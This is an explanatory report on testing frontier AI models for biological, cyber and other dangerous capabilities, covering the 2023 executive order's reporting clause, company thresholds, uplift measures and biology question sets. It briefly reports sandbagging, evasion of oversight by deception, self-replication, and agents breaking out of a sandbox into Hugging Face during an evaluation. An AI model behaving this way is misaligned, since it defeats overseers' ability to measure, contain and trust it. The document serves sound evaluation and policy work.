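# Testing frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: biological weapons, software exploitation and influence over events

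## The 2023 list of capabilities to be reported

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do serious harm or help a person do it. They mainly cover biological weapons, finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and influencing events by operating software or persuading people. AI companies run many of these tests on their own models before release, and government institutes and independent laboratories run others.

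Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required companies to report such results to the US federal government. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, lists four capabilities that the reports had to cover. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but most of these categories still appear in the laws, company policies and government tests of 2026, and anyone designing a test today is likely to start from one of them.

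### The reporting clause

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing large general-purpose models or had shown an intent to do so. The legal authority was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President demand information from industry for the national defense. Companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them. They also had to disclose who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output) and how they protected the weights. Section 4.2(a)(i)(C) also required them to report the results of red-team tests and the measures they had taken in response.

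On biology, the clause covered tests of whether a model helped "non-state actors" by "lowering the barrier to entry" to developing, acquiring or using biological weapons. That wording leaves out state weapons programmes, as well as chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also implies a comparison with what the same person could have done without the model, so a score on a biology exam alone does not show that the model lowers the barrier.

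The software item was "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits". A vulnerability is a security flaw, and an exploit is a working way to use it. The item does not mention the further step of using a finished exploit to break into a live network.

The next item, "the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events", is the vaguest of the four. It could cover activities as different as operating machinery and swaying voters. The order's definitions, in Section 3, do not include the phrase.

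The last item on the list was "the possibility for self-replication or propagation", meaning that a model might copy itself to other computers and keep running there. The biological item depends on a person with a plan, but a model that copies itself may have no human user, so the last item requires a different kind of test.

The clause gives no number for any item and sets no standard for how far a barrier must fall or how difficult a vulnerability must be, so a company could comply by sending whatever scores it had.

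### Which models counted

The reporting duty applied to the "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it does, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health.

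A company could not tell from the definition alone whether it had to report, because the tests were supposed to find out whether a model performed well at dangerous tasks. The White House avoided this problem by using the amount of computation in training as the threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty to report covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

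A separate duty in the order applied to large computing clusters, those with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological one in under 17 minutes. The lower threshold therefore covered specialised biology models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Such models fit the definition badly, since genetic sequences are not obviously "broad data" and the models may well have fewer than tens of billions of parameters. However, the interim rule applied to "any model" above the threshold.

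### A duty to report and no duty to test

The clause required less than its list suggests and, if anything, favoured companies that tested less. Companies had to give the government the results of any red-team testing "that the company has conducted" on the four subjects. A company that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject and broke no rule.

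The list also applied only until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, had developed guidance on red-team testing. After that, companies would report results "based on guidance developed by NIST", and the four named items would no longer apply. The order gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, so the drafters seem to have expected the list to last about nine months.

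### The July 2023 commitments

Several AI companies had already made a voluntary promise to test their models, by accepting the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in July 2023. They agreed to have people inside and outside the company red-team their major new models, and to publish reports that included the safety evaluations. The promise covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2.

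The companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five subjects, and the first four match the order's list in the same sequence. The first is biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the chance that a system will "lower barriers to entry" for people who want to design, obtain or use such weapons. The next three are vulnerability discovery and exploitation, tool use, and the capacity of models to "self-replicate". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a later version from September, has the same wording on cyber capabilities, tools and self-replication. The drafters of the reporting clause probably had the July text at hand, although the resemblance is the only evidence for this.

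The drafters did not copy everything. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which gives three examples of serious risk, also differs.

| Danger | Reporting clause | Order's definition of a dual-use foundation model | July 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, for non-state actors | Yes, for non-experts | Yes |
| Chemical and radiological weapons | No | Yes | Yes |
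| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying out cyber operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting through software or tools | Yes | No | Yes, including control of physical systems |
| Self-replication | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evading human control by deception | No | Yes | No |
| Bias and discrimination | No | No | Yes |

The oddest omission from the list of results to report is deception, since a model could fall under the order because it was good at evading human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Tool use and self-replication are in the list but not in the definition. These mismatches have limited significance, because the definition gives its three dangers only as examples, introduced by "such as". But a tester who takes the reporting clause as a complete list of what worried the government in 2023 will miss chemical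 weapons, nuclear weapons and deception.

In their commitments, the companies had promised to produce results, and the order required them to pass those results to the government. The promise was the weak point because it had no legal force and applied only to the companies that had made it.

### The proposed rule of 2024 and the revocation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline. The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning such models. On September 11, BIS published its proposal for a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024).

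Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company whose large training runs had ended would still have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS left models trained on biological sequences, which had a lower threshold, to a separate survey.

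The reporting requirement would have applied to few companies. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and said that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the computing threshold. The companies' answers would also have been confidential, so outside researchers would have learned nothing from them directly.

In the preamble, where it explained its reasons, BIS listed the four capabilities in almost the same words as the order, but it left them out of the proposed regulation itself. Under the regulation, BIS would ask about the results of "relevant AI red-team testing", along with other information on safety, reliability and national security risks. The agency could have asked about self-replication or biological weapons under those headings, but companies could not have learned from the regulation that it would.

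The order ended before the matter came up. Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. An order he signed in June 2026 instead invites developers to give the government voluntary early access to their models, and focuses mainly on cyber capability.

Commerce most likely abandoned the proposed rule without publishing a withdrawal. In September 2025, months after the order behind the rule was revoked, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced an official agenda that still listed the rule under "Final Rule Stage". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of a later agenda, does not list the rule as either pending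 or withdrawn. That is weak evidence, because the law firm summarised only rules that affect international trade. FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231*, an index of federal rulemaking documents, lists only the 2024 proposal under the rule's docket.

### NIST's guidance on misuse

The guidance that was to replace the list got further but also stopped short of a final version. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government testing and standards body within NIST, issued a first draft in July 2024. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft came out on January 15, 2025, five days before the revocation, with comments open until March 15. The latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is the close of that consultation. A March 2026 update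 to Werner's (2024) *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* describes the guide as still an active initiative in August 2025. If this was the guidance the reporting clause referred to, the "temporary" list remained in force for as long as the order did.

The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), is voluntary. It sets out seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they manage it. It uses marginal risk as its measure, meaning the risk that a model adds to what malicious people could already do.

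The draft is useful to testers largely because it explains why measurement is hard. Causing harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only some of them. Testers cannot safely or ethically imitate a real attacker through every step. Results from a benchmark that takes little effort to run may suggest a danger that disappears under realistic conditions. These are mostly reasons not to overestimate the danger, but the institute also noted that model size and training compute have an "uncertain relationship" to capability. A reporting duty triggered by 10^26 operations is subject to the same uncertainty, since a dangerous model could fall below that threshold.

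NIST did not finish the guide, which would have changed the subject considerably. It covers only deliberate misuse and excludes accidental harm. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and abusive content such as sexual images of children. One long appendix covers chemical and biological misuse, and another covers cyber misuse. The items on tool use and self-replication have no appendix of their own, and a model that copied itself without any malicious user would fall outside the guide's scope.

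### Basic notions of testing

The order defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The word "flaws" does not fit every case. A model that finds a security hole in a web server at an engineer's request is working as intended, and the July commitments acknowledge that cyber capabilities may have useful defensive applications. For the dangers on the list, a red-team evaluation is better understood as a structured test in which people or programs try to draw harmful behaviour or capabilities out of a model. An expert may question the model for days, or a program may give it thousands of prepared problems.

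The four items of the reporting clause mainly concern capability, which is what a model can do when instructed, rather than propensity, which is how often it does so unasked. In an invented example, a model that breaks into a practice network in eight of ten attempts when told to has shown a capability. If testers then ask the same model to repair a slow server, and it breaks into a neighboring machine in one run out of 200, that is a propensity result. Propensity takes far more runs to establish. Even with no break-ins in 200 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

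Some capabilities do not show in conversation, because a model on its own only produces output such as text and cannot move files or send messages. Testers therefore turn the model into an agent, which acts in steps using tools. The software that makes this possible is called a harness. It gives the model the task and a description of the available tools, runs the command the model writes, returns the result, and repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. Testers need a harness to properly test the use of tools "to influence real or virtual events".

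Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block misuse. A biology test can't measure how much a model knows if the model refuses every question, so in safeguards-off testing, the testers use a version whose refusals and misuse filters are disabled. The order's definition supports this practice, because a model counts as dual-use even if users receive it with technical protections. Safeguards can also fail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called them "often underdeveloped and brittle", since a model may comply with a refused request once someone rewords it. A safeguards-off result shows what a person could obtain by defeating the protections or stealing the weights. Testers need the protected version to find out how hard the protections are to defeat.

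## From a listed capability to a measurable threshold

The reporting clause listed four dangers but set no level for any of them. To turn an item such as biological weapons into a test, someone has to decide who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and where a model would help. Testers call a written account of this a threat model. They also need a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards.

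### Designing the test

Setting a measurable threshold starts with specifying the actor. "Non-state actors", the phrase in the reporting clause, could mean a lone student or a well-funded group with its own laboratory, and they would need different kinds of help. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), names a more specific actor in its lower biological threshold, a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's equivalent policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of such a background. Anthropic's second biological threshold concerns a stronger actor, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

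Next, the tester maps the steps from the actor's intention to the harm. OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attempt must pass every stage to succeed, so its overall chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each stage once the actor has reached it. In an invented example where those chances are 90, 80, 5, 70 and 80 percent, the overall chance is about 2 percent.

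The tester can then look for the stage that stops most attempts, which in this example is the third. Perfect help with the second stage would raise its pass rate from 80 to 100 percent, but the overall chance of success only from 2 to 2.5 percent. Modest help with the third stage, raising its pass rate from 5 to 15 percent, would raise the overall chance to 6 percent. A model could score very well on a test of the second stage and barely increase the danger. As models improve, the tester has to repeat this analysis, because a different stage may become the main obstacle.

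The fourth step is to set a baseline for what the actor could do without AI. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date matters because small increases in risk can add up across models. If a developer compared each new model only with the previous one, it could release ten in a row that each added three percentage points to an attacker's chance of success, and never record a rise of more than three. However, a fixed baseline gets harder to reproduce every year. Testers can hardly give a control group the internet of 2021, so they are likely to use today's internet without the AI model.

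The fifth step is to choose a harmless task that requires the same skill as the critical stage. Active Site, a research organisation, did this in a trial in the summer of 2025, according to an essay published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation. Novices carried out basic laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Experts have to judge whether such a task is a good substitute for the dangerous step, because even a precise score on a badly chosen task is a poor measure of the dangerous skill.

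The next step is to choose a metric. For novices trying to build a weapon, the natural metric is the share who complete the whole task. Average scores on separate steps are easier to raise but less informative, because an unfinished weapon harms nobody. Other threat models need different metrics. OpenAI's lower cyber threshold, for example, concerns removing bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations". The number of working attacks one operator can run in a week would measure that scale better than a success rate would.

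The last step is to set the threshold before anyone sees a result, because people who already know the score can usually find a reason to set the threshold just above it. OpenAI's "indicative thresholds", chosen in advance, are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google's "alert thresholds" should give warning that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment. Both are scores or signs that prompt a closer look, not the capability threshold itself.

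### Two ways to calculate uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the AI than with the other resources they would have had. If p0 is the success rate without the AI and p1 the rate with it, uplift can be a difference, p1 − p0, or a ratio, p1 / p0. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders, as these invented cases show.

| Case | p0 | p1 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
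| Hard task | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 3.0 |
| Easier task | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The difference is the number of extra successes per hundred attempts, and the ratio is the factor by which successes multiply. A rule based on success doubling would trigger safeguards for the hard task but not the easier one, while a rule based on a rise of 15 percentage points would trigger them only for the easier task.

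Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If one person in a control group of 100 succeeds and three do in an AI group of the same size, the ratio is 3, but one more success in the control group would cut it to 1.5. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Differences can look negligible for rare events, even ones that would kill thousands of people. Testers should report both p0 and p1 so that readers can calculate either measure.

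The company policies do not settle the choice, because neither gives a number. OpenAI's biological threshold requires "meaningful" assistance, and Anthropic's requires that a model "significantly help". The METR essay, by one of the trial's organisers, mentions 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, but does not propose it as a threshold.

### From uplift to expected incidents

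Neither measure shows how many attacks to expect. For that, a tester needs a rough estimate of the people behind the percentages:

expected incidents = actors × share who try × chance of success

The figures below are invented and describe one year.

| | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Share who try | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
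| Chance of success | 1% | 3% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected incidents | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In this example, the AI raises the novices' success rate by only two percentage points and the experts' by 20. But the novices make 20 attempts a year and the experts make one, so the AI adds 0.4 incidents a year among the novices and 0.2 among the experts. If an expert's attack did ten times as much damage as a novice's, the AI would add more harm among the experts.

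AI could also affect the share who try. People who would have thought an attack was beyond them may attempt one if a model can guide them. If the share of novices who try doubled to 2 percent, there would be 40 attempts, and expected incidents would rise to 1.2 a year, six times the original figure. A typical trial would measure only the threefold rise in success, because its organisers recruit the participants and assign them the task. Safeguards can reduce the share who try if people expect a company's monitoring to catch them.

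The equation is useful for checking which assumption a conclusion depends on, but it is a poor forecasting tool because nobody knows how many would-be attackers there are or what share of them try. Google's thresholds refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and calculating that harm requires estimates of every term in the equation and of the damage per incident. OpenAI sets a minimum for that damage by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

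### Four kinds of evidence

Testers can estimate a model's contribution from question sets, agent tasks, controlled trials with people, or real incidents. Evidence closer to real harm generally takes longer to obtain.

| Evidence | Cost | Closeness to real harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Up to millions of dollars to write, little to repeat | Low: tests knowledge and advice | Models can outgrow them within months |
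| Agent tasks | A safe environment, a harness and computing time | Medium: the model acts, but on a stand-in target | A poor harness hides ability |
| Controlled trials with people | About $1.9 million and over a year's work in one case | Higher: people attempt the physical or digital work | Slow, and limited to the actors recruited |
| Real incidents | No test to build, but investigation and the harm itself | Highest | They come too late and may go undetected |

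A question set can cost more than a trial. The METR essay estimates that the virology question set VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another biology set, cost $2.9 million, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial. A question set is far easier to run again on a new model, but that advantage shrinks if models soon beat it.

Time is a bigger obstacle for trials. Active Site's trial had 153 participants and lasted eight weeks, after a team of four had worked on the project for more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while it ran. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. The essay therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check the quicker tests that companies run on every release. This works only if a company can tighten safeguards after an alarming result,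 and a developer can't withdraw a model's weights once it has published them.

Real incidents are the most direct evidence, but a lack of them is weak reassurance about rare disasters. In the invented example above, AI tripled the expected number of incidents from novices to 0.6 a year. If attacks occur independently at that rate, there is still about a 55 percent chance of a year without any. OpenAI notes in its framework that safeguards may be necessary against harms that have never happened. Incident counts would be much more useful for common crimes such as online fraud.

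Companies combine these kinds of evidence. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers and can follow them with "deep dives", which include expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. Google also considers the history of related incidents when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How the companies word their thresholds

A typical company policy pairs a description of a dangerous ability with the safeguards the company will require when a model has it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares such policies, defines capability thresholds in much the same way. The three leading developers agree on that structure but differ on the actors, the baseline and even the list of dangers.

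| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threshold for weaker actors | Novices can create known threats | People with basic technical training can make or obtain and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Actors with low to medium resources gain enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Biological threshold for stronger actors | Experts can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model completes the production cycle unaided | A well-resourced team no longer needs a world-leading specialist | None |
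| Baseline | Tools of 2021 | Best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons | No generative AI |
| Cyber threshold | Two levels | None | One level |
| Persuasion or manipulation | None | None | One exploratory level |
| Self-replication | Under study, no threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |

OpenAI uses two levels, High for a model that significantly increases an existing danger and Critical for one that creates a new kind of danger without a ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

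Google derives its "Critical Capability Levels" from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Each level is the smallest set of capabilities with which a model could cause such harm. In April 2026 the company added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Self-replication has no threshold of its own in any of the three policies, although it was one of the four items in the reporting clause. OpenAI explains its choice with five criteria: a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do using the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that the threat model for self-replication was not mature enough, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Both decisions may be sensible,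 but the requirement that a danger be measurable excludes capabilities that are hard to measure, which can also be dangerous.

The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. Under its framework's guidelines, OpenAI stops developing a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Google requires a review of the remaining risk before an external release and, at critical levels, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). Both companies may relax their safeguards if another developer already offers a comparable model with weaker protection, though OpenAI says it would do so only if the overall risk did not meaningfully increase.

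Anthropic has moved furthest from automatic rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone, because the least careful developers would set the pace if only the careful ones paused. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving this open allows it to use better tests as they appear, but gives outsiders less to check its decision against.

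These texts may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described its 2025 framework as the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Ruling a capability in or out

A single verified success can show that a model has a capability, even if the next nine attempts fail. Failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the capability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too few attempts, or tested a version that refuses the task. The model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

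Ruling out a capability depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts and computing budget. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats each round's result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better techniques.

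The most convincing evidence that a model cannot help cause a particular harm is its failure at an easier task that the harm requires. A model that cannot answer routine laboratory questions is unlikely to guide a novice through difficult laboratory work, and for years companies could rely on this reasoning. By 2025, models were outperforming experts on most biology question sets. The scores did not show that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, but companies could no longer use the question sets to rule it out.

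A negative trial result is also uncertain. The Active Site trial found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed all three core tasks. This surprised many experts and is a good reason to lower estimates of the danger from mid-2025 models. But 40 percent of the participants never uploaded an image to the AI, so many may not have used its full abilities. The same models might also have been more helpful with tools developed later.

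Companies rule out capabilities on less evidence than a trial. In 2025 OpenAI announced that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the High level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decided this after reviewing the evaluations. Under the framework, the committee may reach that conclusion when results on automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, so the reliability of the decision depends on the choice of tests and threshold scores.

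When the evidence settles neither question, a developer can make a precautionary designation, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold and applying the safeguards without claiming to have shown that it has the capability. OpenAI took a similar precaution in August 2026 with a forthcoming model, Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification. OpenAI still paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. After further tests, it designated the model Critical on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*.

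The case for acting early is that safeguards can take months to build, while a dangerous model may be ready for release within weeks. False alarms also do harm, since filters against weapons research can block legitimate scientists. Readers of a company's report need to check whether the company found that a model reached a level or only could not rule it out, because counting precautionary designations would overstate how many models have demonstrated the capability.

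### The risk of choosing the wrong actor

Threat models are partly guesses, so even a careful test may measure the chances of success for the wrong kind of attacker. A trial with novices reveals little about whether AI would help a team of experts design a new weapon. The METR essay acknowledges that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat model. Trials with experts would be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit, success in novel research is hard to define, and the work needs closer supervision.

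In a partial reply, the essay's author argues that the trial is informative about many other threats, especially because models that score higher on benchmarks in one subject appear to score higher in others too. This is a reasonable argument about the models but a weaker one about the people using them, because a model that is better at both virology and chemistry may still help a novice a great deal and an expert hardly at all.

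The actor may also be the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, is not enough on its own to contain highly capable models. The company's 2025 framework had already described models that might bypass sandboxing, but its table of thresholds required safeguards only under cybersecurity against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions. An outside critic pointed this out soon after the framework was published, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and was "moderately worried" about the thresholds, especially the cyber one.

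Developers can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong actor by testing for several and revising the list. Anthropic sets separate thresholds for people with basic training and for well-resourced teams. Google reviews its framework at least once a year and uses what it learns from monitoring released models. Developers can't safely wait for an incident to identify the right actor when the weapon involved could kill millions of people.

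Another option is to set limits on general ability, without naming an actor. Late in 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits, under which developers would show adequate safeguards before a model passed each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Like the order's limit on training operations, perplexity is easier to define than a novice's chance of making a weapon, but someone still has to work out how much danger a given value represents.

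## Biological weapons: the concern and tests of the model alone

The reporting clause covered help for non-state actors because governments need such help least. A state that wants biological weapons can hire trained scientists and give them laboratories and years to work, so a model's advice adds little. A small group may have none of these resources. "Lowering the barrier to entry" refers to the danger that many more people could make a serious attempt.

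### Expertise as the obstacle

The concern depends on the claim that few such groups have succeeded because they lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. Anyone can read much of the relevant science in journals, but laboratory work also takes this skill. When a beginner follows written instructions and the experiment fails, there are many possible causes, and an experienced colleague can often spot the mistake. If a model could do the same, groups that would have given up might carry on.

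The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect. It had a great deal of money, members with scientific training, its own laboratories and a leader who wanted to kill on a large scale. In the first half of the 1990s it attempted several biological attacks, which caused no known deaths. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon instead, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members in prison for a 2011 study of the sect's weapons programmes, thought a lack of tacit knowledge helped explain why the biological attacks failed.

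The same history also supports the opposite argument, that materials, organisation and intent matter more. Danzig and colleagues found that the sect's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes but distorted how members developed and assessed the weapons. Better technical advice would not have fixed that. A group also needs equipment, somewhere to work undisturbed and people who can keep a secret, none of which a model supplies. Few groups have ever seriously wanted a biological weapon, which on this view explains why there have been few attacks.

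The disagreement is about which obstacle stops most attempts. Aum had the intent, money and people but still failed at the technical work, which supports the argument from expertise for groups of that kind. But Aum is only one case, and a lone attacker might fail much earlier, before technical advice made any difference.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* describes five cases, disclosed in September 2026, in which Anthropic banned people who had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. All of them were working scientists, and Anthropic could not say that they intended harm. Five cases are too few to show who the likely attackers are, especially since a scientist's detailed requests may be easier to notice than a beginner's. Still, they are a reason to test how much a model helps skilled people as well as novices.

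### Development, acquisition and use

The clause covers the "development, acquisition, and use" of biological weapons, each of which needs its own tests. For development, testers can examine a model's knowledge of laboratory work, its ability to find out why an experiment failed, and its skill at biological design. Acquisition depends partly on getting past controls meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous material. One such control is DNA-synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers have requested. A test can measure whether a model helps someone get around this screening.

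Use is the hardest part to test, because nobody can safely rehearse it and a detailed public test could itself serve as a guide. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, published in July, lists five automated biological tests, none of which covers use. Public results therefore mostly concern the first two parts of the clause.

### Question sets

One early question set was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology. Specialists wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but not hazardous in itself. GPT-4 answered more than 80 percent of the biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. That left little room to tell later models apart, so WMDP is now saturated and mainly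 of historical interest. Li and colleagues also intended it as a way to check whether developers had removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

LAB-Bench, which Jon Laurent and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse published the same year, tests models on ordinary biological research. Its more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as searching the literature, reading figures, correcting laboratory procedures and working with DNA sequences. A model may decline to answer, so the paper reports its correct answers both as a share of all questions and as a share of those it attempted. Biologists answered a sample for comparison, and in 2024 they generally did better than the models.

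Anthropic used LAB-Bench to assess Claude Opus 4 in 2025 (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025) and still used part of it for Claude Opus 4.5. The July 2026 tests did not include it, probably because models had matched the experts on much of it. Parts of it remain difficult in a stricter form. When OpenAI removed the answer options from the questions on laboratory procedures, its GPT-5.3-Codex model, released in February 2026, scored 43.8 percent against an expert baseline of 54 percent.

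The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the test most relevant to the argument about tacit knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. Virologists wrote questions about problems in practical laboratory work, many with images, and chose ones whose answers are hard to find online. Other virologists then answered questions in their own specialities, with internet access, and averaged 22.1 percent.

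That low figure is partly due to the scoring. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, and the judgements are independent, their chance of getting a question with n statements right is q^n. On questions with six statements, an expert who judges about 78 percent of statements correctly would score about 23 percent, and a model that judges about 92 percent correctly would score about 61 percent. The models are ahead of the experts on either measure, but scoring whole questions widens their lead in this example from 14 points to 38.

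In 2026 Anthropic reported VCT scores of 45 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 47 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 56 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 59 percent for Claude Opus 5. All four scored at least twice as high as the experts, so the test no longer helps a developer rule out dangerous capabilities. It still distinguishes between models, so it is not saturated in the strict sense.

Models whose weights anyone can download now do nearly as well. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's open-weight model Beam with 12 other open models on the text-only part of VCT and three newer question sets from SecureBio. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory knowledge, World-Class Biology contains research scenarios that require written answers, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity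 experts selected for their potential use in weapons.

| Question set | Questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

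Of the four expert figures, only the one for text-only VCT is the experts' own score. SecureBio describes the other three only as scores that exceed the expert median or mean. On the human pathogen questions, all 13 models beat the reference, and the top five were within one point of each other. Each model answered the 100 questions three times, so one point is three answers out of 300, and Beam's first place is little evidence that it is better than the other four.

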